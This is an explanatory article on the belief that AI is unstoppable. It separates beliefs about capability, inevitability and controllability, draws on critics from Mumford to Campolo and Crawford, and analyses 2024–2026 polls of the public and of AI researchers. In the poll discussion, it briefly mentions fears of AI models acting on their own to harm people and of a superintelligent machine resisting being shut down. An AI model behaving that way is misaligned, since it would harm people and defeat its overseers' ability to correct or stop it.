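# Belief in AI as an unstoppable technology, and how it shapes responses to AI risk

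## What it means to believe that AI is unstoppable

Many people, some hopeful and others fearful, describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a force that will pass every limit and that nobody can stop or, in the end, control. Critics call this attitude technology worship, meaning that it treats a technology as a power above human limits and human choice. Writers have said much the same about machinery since the early nineteenth century. The attitude matters now because governments and companies are deciding how fast to build AI and under what rules, and a person who thinks that nothing can change the outcome has little reason to care what they decide. Critics usually worry that the attitude makes people underestimate their influence over AI, but people can also overestimate it, and the same person can do both about different things.

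### Several beliefs behind one remark

Suppose that a software engineer hears a proposal to slow AI development and answers, "It will happen anyway." What does she believe?

She may be predicting that AI will do most of her job within a few years. This is a capability belief, meaning a belief about what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. In public debate, such beliefs usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, and surveys often give none.

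Or she may think that if her company stops, a rival will carry on, and if her country stops, another country will. This is an inevitability belief, meaning a belief that AI will reach some stage whatever people decide. Her forecast does not commit her to it, just as someone can predict the result of an election without thinking that the voters have no choice.

Someone who calls AI unstoppable may mean that we will not be able to control it once we have built it, which is an uncontrollability belief. If she says this cheerfully, she may also believe that the technology will save us, for example from disease or scarcity, and so see no point in stopping it even if we could.

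None of these beliefs implies the others, and people combine them in different ways. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a technology policy conference in Washington about what he called the "San Francisco consensus", the view that AGI will arrive within three to five years and then extend its own abilities without human input. Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, recounts in the magazine Compact that Schmidt compared the task ahead to getting through the eye of a needle without killing everybody, in order to reach a "promised land". The consensus therefore combines a strong belief about AI's capabilities with a hope of rescue and an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It does not include the belief that control is impossible, since Schmidt's comparison allows for getting through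 safely.

Now take a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and thinks it easy to control, because engineers will choose its goals and keep a hand on the power supply. She holds a capability belief with no uncontrollability belief at all. Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* attributes something close to this pair to the leaders of technology companies, who on its account want to believe both in AI's divine power and in our ability to tame it. (That is a hostile critic's description, and not how those leaders describe themselves.)

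A person can just as coherently believe that AGI would escape human control but that its development is not inevitable. In 2023, a group of scientists and others called for a moratorium on AI development. Someone who fears losing control of AGI has good reason to sign such a call, but signing makes little sense unless they think a moratorium could work.

A person can even believe that AI is unstoppable while thinking little of the technology. An office worker may find that chatbots do her job badly and still expect her employer to install them. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, denying that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. A reader could accept that and still expect investors to keep investing heavily in whatever is called AI.

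Because the beliefs are separate, evidence for one often does not support another. For example, a test result can show what a system can do without showing whether a government could have prevented anyone from building it.

### Steering development and controlling systems

Human influence over AI can mean steering its development or controlling existing systems. Steering means influencing whether, when and how people build and use AI, as a parliament does when it bans some use of AI or a firm does when it postpones a release. An engineer who shuts down a misbehaving program is controlling a system, which means influencing what it does. The inevitability belief is that people cannot steer development, at least past a certain point, and the uncontrollability belief is that they cannot control the systems.

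A person can misjudge either kind of influence, in either direction.

| Kind of influence | Underestimating it | Overestimating it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering development | "Nobody can stop this," when laws, budgets or agreements could delay or redirect it | "We can stop whenever we like," when rivals would carry on regardless |
| Controlling systems | "Nothing could keep it in check," when workable safeguards exist | "It is just a tool, we can switch it off," when the safeguards would fail |

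These are errors only if the speaker is wrong about the facts. If competition between states really leaves no room for delay, then someone who says that nobody can stop AI is right.

The phrase "just a tool" comes from ordinary commentary. A writer in Salon (2026) asked whether people had forgotten that AI is a tool, like rockets or medications, and that what matters is who uses it and how. The writer also grants, in the article's opening lines, that AI has become part of everyday life "for better or worse". These views are compatible, since the writer treats the spread of AI as settled and its behaviour as the user's responsibility.

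Taken a little further, the two halves of that attitude become a familiar argument for building AI quickly: a rival will build it anyway, so we had better build it first, and we will keep it safe. People who argue this may be underestimating steering and overestimating control. A campaigner who wants a worldwide ban because they think no safeguard could ever hold may be making the opposite mistakes. Asking whether either "believes in human agency" would reveal little, because each may overestimate one form of it and underestimate the other.

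It also matters whose influence the speaker has in mind. The engineer is probably right that her own resignation would not stop AI, but it does not follow that her company, her government, or twenty governments together could do nothing. An efficacy belief is the belief that an action open to oneself or one's group would make a difference, so she can doubt her own influence and still believe that her group has some. Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome. An inevitability belief makes fatalism tempting but does not entail it. Someone certain that AGI will come may still think that she can affect how safe the first systems are, or who owns them.

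### Where the ideas come from

The best-known critic of the belief that technology will save us is the American historian Lewis Mumford, who challenged it in books such as *Technics and Civilization* (1934) and *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). He used the phrase "the myth of the machine" for the idea that technical development inherently improves human life. McGlynn, who applies Mumford to AI, compares the myth to theodicy, the branch of theology that tries to explain evil without blaming God. Believers credit the benefits to the technology itself and blame the harms on misuse or carelessness. McGlynn sees this in talk about AI at work, where people tell employees who fear replacement that they have not prepared properly. Mumford added that modern societies had come to value speed and efficiency as ends in themselves, and so adopted new products without asking what they were for.

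Mumford thought that the gates of the "technocratic prison" would open as soon as people chose to walk out, which means that their belief that technology was unstoppable did much to confine them. One could reply that much experience supports faith in technology, since life expectancy in the United States rose by more than thirty years over his lifetime. Those who hold that society shapes technology would object to treating "the machine" as the source of either the benefits or the damage, because this leaves out the laboratories, firms and public health services that decided, for example, who got penicillin.

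In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) used the title phrase as a general label for the belief that technology follows its own course, independent of human direction. He called the notion "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and then asked why so many level-headed people had held it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that the spread of technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control and might be better regarded as a biological process. The philosopher Martin Heidegger wrote that technological advance "can never be stopped". The biologist René Dubos more carefully said that technology cannot escape human control in theory, but that in practice it is proceeding on an essentially independent course.

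Dubos thought that people could steer technology but were failing to, whereas Heidegger's version of the belief rules out steering. Many people who say "it will happen anyway" about AI may mean only what Dubos meant. If so, they could change their minds on seeing someone steer AI successfully, while a follower of Heidegger would have to explain the success away.

Winner treated the belief as a symptom. In his account, people in Western societies expect to control what they make, and when everyday experience contradicts that expectation, they say that technology has a life of its own. He found that the belief covered several different complaints. Some writers describe an expanding technology that gradually transforms the human world, and others describe large technical systems that seem to grow by themselves. Still others describe individuals who are dwarfed by the systems around them and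 must use them to survive. This last complaint can be entirely accurate even where a legislature could change those systems.

Winner also set out objections to his own theme. George Kateb, a political theorist, scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own and turn their makers into servants, and attributed it to a stale fear of machines. Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American military economy, objected to theories that treat people as captives of their weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. This is the central objection of those who think society shapes technology. If officials and contractors drive an arms race, blaming the weapons hides the people one would have to persuade or vote out. Winner granted that such criticisms made a great deal of sense and that his approach was one-sided. He kept it because he thought the usual ways of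 talking about politics missed something real in people's experience.

Winner also gave an example of the belief being used to excuse wrongdoing. In his memoirs, Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the Nazi regime's crimes. Winner thought a modern audience could understand the excuse, but that it did not justify the crimes.

Winner's label covers technology as a whole, and Kateb could treat the idea of a machine with its own will as a joke. Since 1977, this has become a technical question, and engineers can test whether a particular AI system might act against its makers' intentions. A person can share all of Melman's doubts about runaway technology in general and still worry that a particular system might do this.

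*Technopoly* (1992), by the American media critic Neil Postman, is about authority more than control. Postman divides cultures into three kinds. Tool-using cultures keep their tools in the service of religion, art and politics. In technocracies, tools compete with those traditions and begin to displace them. A technopoly deifies technology, looks to it for authorisation and satisfaction, and takes orders from it. Postman thought the computer suited such a culture perfectly because of the claim that it thinks better than we do. He also held that a technology's uses follow largely from its form, so that once a society admits it, it "plays out its hand". This claim was easy for the social-shaping side to criticise. The sociologists David Croteau and William Hoynes objected that such arguments underestimate the users of a technology, and Alexander Star, reviewing the book in *The New Republic*,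 objected that Postman neglected how people actually develop, adapt and regulate technologies. Both objections concern people's ability to steer technology and don't refute Postman's point about deference, because people may still defer to a computer's answer when they should not.

Postman's claim about form and use is a strong version of technological determinism, the theory that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The standard objection is that a society's desires and demands drive technological development. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example of new drugs, which exist because people wanted treatments for conditions they already had. The objection is persuasive for drugs, but less so for technologies that people adopt because they would be at a disadvantage to others who have them.

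Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, built his defence of determinism on such cases. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), he observed that critics mostly use the phrase to dismiss claims, and he proposed that it would be more useful as a name for claims that put greater emphasis on technology's autonomous and society-shaping tendencies. He argued that determinists and their opponents can each be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. The history of a single invention shows engineers and customers making choices. Those choices may matter less over centuries and across many states, because societies that refuse a useful technology suffer in military and economic competition, and this limits the paths societies can take. This account does not attribute a will to machines, so Kateb's ridicule does not apply to it. An opponent can still reply that competition is between people,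 who sometimes agree to limit it. Dafoe's mechanism does not settle the factual question of whether rivals could do so over AI.

Other scholars study the belief's political effects. If technology sets its own course, citizens cannot change that course by voting. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars of science and technology have long recognised this antidemocratic implication, and examines the social processes that lead people to see some technologies as unavoidable. On this view, people can acquire the belief from daily life rather than from books or speeches. Someone who cannot do her job or reach her bank without a smartphone has learned that certain technologies are compulsory, and may well expect the same of AI.

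Richard Slaughter, an Australian futures researcher, traces the belief to American culture. In *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, Slaughter (2024) argues that the rise of Silicon Valley was never inevitable and only came to look so, partly through marketing and partly through a long habit of identifying rapid technical development with "the future". Scholars call this kind of view a sociotechnical imaginary, meaning a picture of the future a technology will bring that a group shares and uses to guide policy. Slaughter quotes the writer Naomi Klein, who suspects AI companies of hoping that courts and policymakers will give up in the face of the "supposed inevitability of it all". If she is right, the belief helps to make itself true, because companies go unregulated when regulators think regulation is hopeless. Klein and Slaughter offer this as an interpretation and do not test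 why any particular official failed to act.

### Magic and certainty

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020) adapted the older critique to deep learning, an AI technique in which a layered network finds patterns in large amounts of data. Researchers can measure how accurate such a network is but often cannot explain why. Campolo and Crawford use the title phrase for a way of talking that presents deep learning as magical, because it lies outside present scientific knowledge, and also as deterministic, because it can supposedly detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and social character. "Determinism" here refers to certainty in judging people, rather than to the theory of the same name that technology develops by its own logic.

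One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is AlphaGo, the program from Google subsidiary DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A *Wired* reporter called one of its moves beautiful and said no human would have played it. They answer that the program had trained on a massive set of earlier games and was doing mathematical optimisation, at scales far beyond human play but within fixed rules.

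A more troubling case is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University used a deep network to classify people as gay or straight from dating-site photographs. The software was right for 81% of men and 71% of women, against 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures had taken the place of an explanation. The study covered only white faces, and its human judges were one group of online workers, whose results are weak evidence about human abilities in general. Wang and Kosinski defended doing the research partly by arguing that governments and companies seemed to be using such classifiers already. They meant this as a warning, but it also resembles the argument that "it will happen anyway".

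Campolo and Crawford worry most about responsibility. If a system is both superhumanly accurate and beyond understanding, its makers can take credit for its power and, when something goes wrong, claim they could not have known. Williams makes the same charge in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024), arguing that hype lets AI's proponents claim to have built something very powerful that they are neither responsible for nor in control of. In legal scholarship, Thomasen and Kellen's *Smoke & Mirrors* (2025) describes the appeal to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. Speer's defence had the same structure.

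The evidence here consists of quotations from researchers, companies and journalists. The quotations show that people talk this way, and it is easy to see whom such talk would excuse, but they do not show that any court or regulator has excused a developer because of it. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "a kind of magic", in an interview that Campolo and Crawford quote, he was also describing a real gap in the theory. Campolo and Crawford accept that the gap exists, but they object when people deploy the systems in courts and hospitals anyway and treat the gap as a reason not to ask questions. Since they hold that designers and institutions shape these systems, the social-shaping objection to Winner and Postman does not apply to them. A sceptic would be more likely to say that they attribute too much to language, and that people can also come to believe AI is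 uncontrollable by watching a system misbehave.

### Who calls it worship

Hardly anyone says that they themselves worship AI. The exception is Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who registered a church called Way of the Future and told the American tax authority that it would worship a godhead based on AI. Epstein recounts this in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Otherwise, critics apply the label, or something like it, to other people, usually technology executives and investors. McGlynn applies it more broadly, both to "boomers" who expect AI to go well and to "doomers" who fear that it will kill everyone, because he says both groups believe in the promised land and disagree only about the chances of getting there.

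People accused of "technology worship" reply that they are extrapolating from observable trends. The term may be a fair description of their attitude, but it doesn't show that their forecast is wrong, so their reply still needs an answer on its merits. Someone who expects AGI with something like religious fervour may be right about the date, and someone with no such feelings may believe AGI is inevitable purely because of Dafoe's argument about competition.

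Technology worship is also hard to measure. There does not seem to be an established scale for it, meaning a tested set of questions that gives each respondent a score. Studies measure its parts, such as when people expect AGI, whether they think rules could slow it down, and how confident they are that humans will stay in control. So nobody can say what share of the public worships AI, or even whether people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others. If most respondents to a survey expect AGI within ten years, for example, that is a belief about capability. Researchers would have to ask another question to learn whether the respondents think anyone could prevent it.

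## What surveys of the public show

Pollsters have asked many questions about AI, mostly about whether people worry about it and what they want governments to do. Few have asked whether people think anyone can influence it, and the questions that come closest are narrower than they look.

### Control over AI in one's own life

In 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts how much control they had over whether AI plays a part in their own lives. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at recent AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, reports that 59% of the public and 46% of the experts said they had little or no control. Only 14% of the public and 23% of the experts thought they had a great deal or quite a bit.

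The question is about keeping AI out of one's own affairs, which is narrower than whether "most Americans feel powerless over AI". Someone could answer "none at all" and still think that Congress could steer AI's development, or that engineers could control the systems they build. The experts' answers also suggest this narrower reading. Those in private companies were about as likely as those in universities to say that they had little or no control (46% and 47%). A researcher at an AI company may have more influence over the technology than almost anyone in the country, but she still can't stop her insurer from running her claim through a model.

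Similar shares of the public (55%) and the experts (57%) also wanted more control, but a quarter of the public did not know how much control they wanted, compared with 4% of the experts. This may be partly because people don't notice much of the AI they interact with, which makes it hard to judge their control over it. Most of the experts (79%) thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of the public thought that they themselves did.

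Pew asked again in June 2025. According to New Space Economy (2025), a website that summarised the results, 57% said they had little or no control and 13% said they had a lot, both almost unchanged. But the share who wanted more control had risen to 61%, and Pew Research Center (2025) listed this wish among its main findings.

An older British survey came closer to asking about steering. In 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal reported that most people in a nationally representative sample felt unable to influence AI. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, and others gave some version of technological determinism. People who blame companies think that somebody else is steering AI, which was Melman's point, while people who give the determinist answer think that nobody is. Counting only the share who felt unable to influence AI would hide this difference. Most respondents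 were surely right about their influence as individuals, since one person in Britain cannot do much about what a laboratory in California builds.

### Consequences that people cannot control

In August 2025, Ipsos polled 4,446 American adults for Reuters and asked about something closer to the belief that AI can't be controlled. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% said that AI will have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control".

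Even the full wording is about controlling the consequences of AI, not the systems themselves. Drivers can control their cars, for example, but nobody controlled all the effects of cars on cities. A respondent might have been thinking of a superintelligent machine that resists being shut down, or of teenagers who stop learning to write. The statement also combines two claims, that the consequences are unpredictable and that they are uncontrollable. It's unclear how someone should answer if she predicts that AI will cause mass unemployment and thinks nobody will be able to prevent it.

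The same poll suggests that people who expect AI to have uncontrollable consequences are not necessarily fatalistic about regulation, although Ipsos did not present the results that way. In the poll, 68% said that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety. If Ipsos put both questions to the whole sample, at least 35% of respondents must have both expected uncontrollable consequences and wanted regulation, because 67% and 68% add up to 135%. That is more than half of those who expected uncontrollable consequences. The two views are not necessarily inconsistent, since a town that can't control a river in flood can still forbid people to build on the flood plain.

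### Too fast

Polls in 2026 found that most Americans think AI is moving too quickly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% said so in a Fox News poll in January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the figure at 63% in mid-February. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a figure of 71% from a YouGov poll for *The Economist*.

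The most recent figure on the pace of AI development is from AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September thought AI was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The Associated Press's story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, also gives the share who thought the pace was about right.

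| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The differences between these numbers could easily come from how the pollsters asked the question, rather than from a rising trend. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the other two polls picked one of the three answers. If you leave out Pew's unsure respondents, its figure for "too quickly" becomes 75%, higher than any of the others. It is safe to conclude that a clear majority of Americans thought AI was moving too fast all year, and that hardly any thought it was moving too slowly. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was moving too fast.

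"Too fast" expresses disapproval, and people can disapprove of the pace of AI without having any view on whether it could be slowed. Disapproval also differs from surprise. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can think that and be pleased about it. Two people whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story seem to share something like a belief in inevitability, yet they might well answer a question about pace differently. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. He says that there is nothing he can do to control AI and that "It's going to evolve." Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, says that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own", and that the speed doesn't bother her.

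### Slowing down

In September 2026, soon after the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, Ipsos asked 1,277 adults online whether slowing down AI development would be a good or a bad thing. According to the Reuters report on the poll, carried by The Straits Times as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said it would be good and 13% said it would be bad, with a margin of error of 3 points. The rest were unsure or did not answer.

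This is a large majority among those with an opinion, but the question asks people to judge an outcome, and they can call it good without thinking it possible. Most people would say it would be good if nobody ever got cancer. The 55% could consist almost entirely of people who think a slowdown is feasible, or of people who would like one but think it hopeless. The other answers are just as ambiguous. Someone might call a slowdown bad because she wants the benefits of AI soon, or because she thinks only the United States would slow down and China would then win. Some of the third who gave no opinion may have thought the question pointless.

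People who support an AI slowdown might be less likely to vote for a candidate who promises one if they think it is impossible. They might tell a pollster they favour a slowdown, then vote on another issue, such as the price of petrol.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and that more wanted to slow it down. Most also thought that the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive, and had to do so faster than China. These wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. But most Americans don't think that it is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 36% thought China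 was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were level and 33% were not sure. Someone who wants a slowdown but thinks that China is ahead and that the United States must beat it has a reason to doubt that the country can slow down without losing the race. The polls do not show how many people reason this way.

Polls also suggest that many people would put safety ahead of winning the AI race if they had to choose. In Pew's June survey, which asked about American leadership in AI by itself, 43% called it extremely or very important and another 34% somewhat important. When Ipsos asked people in September to choose between priorities, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said it was more important for the United States to stay ahead of the world. The two questions differ in more than format, so the figures are not directly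 comparable. Still, many people who would like their country to lead seem not to think that leading outweighs everything else. Stephanie Stewart, a schoolteacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, objected to the argument that America has to do something because China is doing it, which is the competitive argument that Dafoe thinks makes technologies hard to refuse.

### Wanting human control and expecting it

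About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Democrats and Republicans agreed on this, though they disagreed about how much weight to give competition with China. Americans expressed similar views in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, when Dafoe and another political scientist, Baobao Zhang, surveyed 2,000 adults through YouGov. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports that 82% thought AI or robots needed careful management.

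But people can want a city to make ending homelessness a priority and still doubt that it will succeed, so we need other survey questions to find out what they expect of AI.

In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania twice asked adults whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. It surveyed mostly the same people both times, using a panel recruited by random sampling. According to its topline report, 65% of 1,330 adults said in February and March that the government had done too little, as did 68% of 1,320 adults in June and July. The increase could easily be due to chance. In the second survey, 8% said that the government had done too much.

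Saying that the government has done too little about AI suggests that it could have done more. People don't usually complain that the government has done too little to prevent earthquakes, though they do complain about building codes. So this answer is probably better evidence that people believe AI can be steered than any of the majorities in favor of slowing it down. The evidence is indirect, because a person might also say "too little" just to express dislike of AI or of the government.

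In the Fox News poll from January, only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down slightly from 39% in 2023. Some voters may lack confidence because they think officials are incompetent or too close to the companies, even if they believe officials could keep up with AI if they tried. The poll therefore doesn't establish RealClearPolling's conclusion that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. In a newer Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted for ABC News and *The Washington Post* between 9 and 13 October 2026, 49% trusted neither party and two-thirds thought the federal government was not doing enough, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

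Together, these answers resemble Dubos's view of technology in general, that people could steer it but are failing to. This interpretation is a guess, since it combines separate answers. If it is right, much of what looks like resignation about AI is distrust of politicians, and a competent law might change people's minds.

This kind of distrust was already present in 2018, when only 26% of the people Zhang and Dafoe surveyed had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41% for technology companies in general. Trust did not predict whether a person supported developing AI. This surprised Zhang and Dafoe, because research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had led them to expect a link.

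Confidence in AI can also depend on who is in power. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, with a Republican in the White House, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The technology was the same for both parties, so it cannot alone explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. Majorities of both parties still supported strict regulation (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans).

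Annenberg also asked about new data centres in respondents' own areas. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% between its two waves, a change far too large to be chance. The 72% opposition that the ABC poll found in October does not show a further rise, because a quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed the centres, and ABC's figures show that few of its respondents could have given that answer. A data centre is a part of AI development that a county board can refuse, and perhaps people object more readily to things they think they can stop. But neither pollster asked whether respondents thought they could block a data centre, and many of them may have been thinking about noise and electricity bills.

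### Fears of losing control

Claims that the public thinks AI is uncontrollable often come from polls about danger. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The worry about decisions is about dependence, which is closer to Postman's complaint than to a fear of runaway machines. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

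These polls measure how much people fear losing control of AI, not whether they believe control is impossible. Someone who sees a high risk of extinction may well think that the right safeguards would lower it, and the worry would be a reason to want them. Someone who thinks nothing could help might give the same answer to the question about risk.

### Polls by campaign groups

One poll asked people both what they wanted and what they expected. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, but around half expected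 developers to build advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards".

These last two figures imply that at least about 45% of the sample expected fast, unregulated development but did not support it. This is the clearest sign in any of these polls that people can want AI to develop more slowly without expecting that it will.

The institute had an interest in the result, though. It gave participants short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI" before asking for their views, which may have affected their answers. The condition "until it is proven safe and controllable" is also hard to oppose, since few people want to say they favour unsafe machines. Independent pollsters have found similar majorities for more regulation, so the institute's figures are not obviously wrong, but those pollsters asked different questions, and their results can't confirm its figure for superhuman AI. The finding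 on expectations is less suspect, because a campaign for regulation gains less from showing that people expect it to fail.

People can also expect reckless development without believing that it is inevitable. They may be certain that Congress could act but think that it will do nothing.

The institute also found that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, which is a belief about what AI will be able to do. Futurism reports that 70% of over 1,400 Californians polled by TechEquity saw a need for strong laws on AI and AI companies. This result also concerns what people want, and TechEquity is an advocacy group that wants such laws itself.

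### How countries differ

Almost all the survey evidence so far concerns the United States, where pollsters ask about AI most often. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, has the widest comparison between countries. It draws on an Ipsos survey from March and April 2025 that asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly.

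| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 31% |
| Japan | 32% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| France | 42% |
| Germany | 49% |
| Average of all countries | 54% |
| India | 65% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Singapore | 81% |

Americans came last, although most of the leading AI companies are based in their country and their government is better placed than almost any other to steer them. Singaporeans came first, but this doesn't show that they think they can steer AI's development. Singapore's government can regulate how the country's hospitals and banks use AI, and its citizens may trust it to do that well, but it cannot order a company in San Francisco to postpone a model. A Singaporean could therefore trust the government completely and still believe that AGI will arrive whatever Singapore decides.

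In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries a related question, whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. In the United States, 44% said they did and 47% said they did not. "Effectively" and "responsibly" are different standards, and Pew and Ipsos sample people differently, so a gap of a few points between countries in different surveys means little. The 50-point gap between Singapore and the United States in the same survey is harder to attribute to wording or sampling, though it may reflect general trust in government as much as views about AI.

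A society can expect enormous change from AI and still trust its government to regulate it. In Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, more than 80% of respondents said that AI products and services would profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years, and at least 70% trusted their government to regulate AI. People in all four countries were also more excited than nervous about AI. These results count against the idea that people who expect AI to transform everything become resigned to it, although they are national averages and do not show that the same individuals gave both answers.

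### Whether people think it is too late

Commentators sometimes claim that the public regards AI as inevitable. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says that Americans see its expansion as "all but inevitable", and cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% expected to use AI tools more in the future and the same share said that products using AI made them nervous. The first figure measures how people expect to behave, so the two figures do not establish reluctant acceptance. Some will use AI more because their employers require it, and others because they like it. They could answer the question without judging whether a government could have prevented AI from spreading.

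In September 2025, the science magazine Live Science invited readers to vote and give their reasons in a poll titled *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*. Of the 1,787 who had voted when it reported the results, 46% wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until developers had proper safeguards, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. However, Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* took its headline from the comments, where most readers said it was already too late even to think about a delay.

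The votes and comments from Live Science's readers cannot tell us how many people think it is too late. These readers selected themselves by visiting a science website, clicking on an article about a threat to humanity and, in the commenters' case, choosing to write a response. More votes would not have removed that bias. Almost half of the voters wanted to stop AI now, while CBS News, using a representative sample a year later, found that very few Americans wanted to stop it completely. The questions differed, and opinion may have changed in between, but a difference that large is a reason to be wary of generalising from Live Science's readers.

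The poll is still useful as an illustration. A reader could vote to stop AI and then comment that it was too late without contradicting herself, because the vote was about what should happen and the comment was about what could happen. A pollster would count her as a supporter of stopping AI based on her vote alone, but as a fatalist based on her comment alone.

Academic research does not fill much of the gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to 2025. It found that AGI, the stage of AI whose inevitability people argue about most, was almost absent from the empirical work. The review looked for technological determinism in how each study's researchers thought about technology, not in the public's answers.

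Theusch's remark that AI is going to evolve may mean that he thinks no law could slow it down, or that he thinks a law could but a truck driver in Minnesota has no way to get one passed. A pollster could distinguish these views by asking whether an act of Congress would slow AI development, and then whether people like the respondent could do anything to get one passed.

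## What surveys of AI researchers show

In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked people who work on AI whether AGI is inevitable. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed or strongly agreed that it is, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

AI researchers know more than most people about what engineers could build. But whether AI is unstoppable also depends on whether governments and companies could decide not to build it, and training in machine learning doesn't provide expertise on that.

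### The UCL survey

The team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 of the responses, which represent about 4% of the people it invited. The 7.6% response rate it reports counts everyone who started. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or other research organisations, although companies build the most advanced systems.

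*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's first report on the survey, lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. Half of the respondents expressed no such sense, and those who did may have meant different things by it. The survey did not define AGI. As Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, the question also set no timeline, so a researcher who expects AGI next year and one who expects it in three centuries could both have agreed.

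"Inevitable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nothing in nature prevents AGI and somebody will eventually build it, or it could make the much stronger claim that AGI would arrive even if every major government tried to prevent it. Some of those who agreed may not have been considering government opposition.

### Believers who want to go faster

Researchers who believed AI was inevitable were much more likely than other researchers to say that AI development should go as quickly as possible. This suggests that the belief doesn't simply make people fatalistic, since someone who wants AI to arrive sooner presumably thinks people can affect when it arrives, even if they can't affect whether it does.

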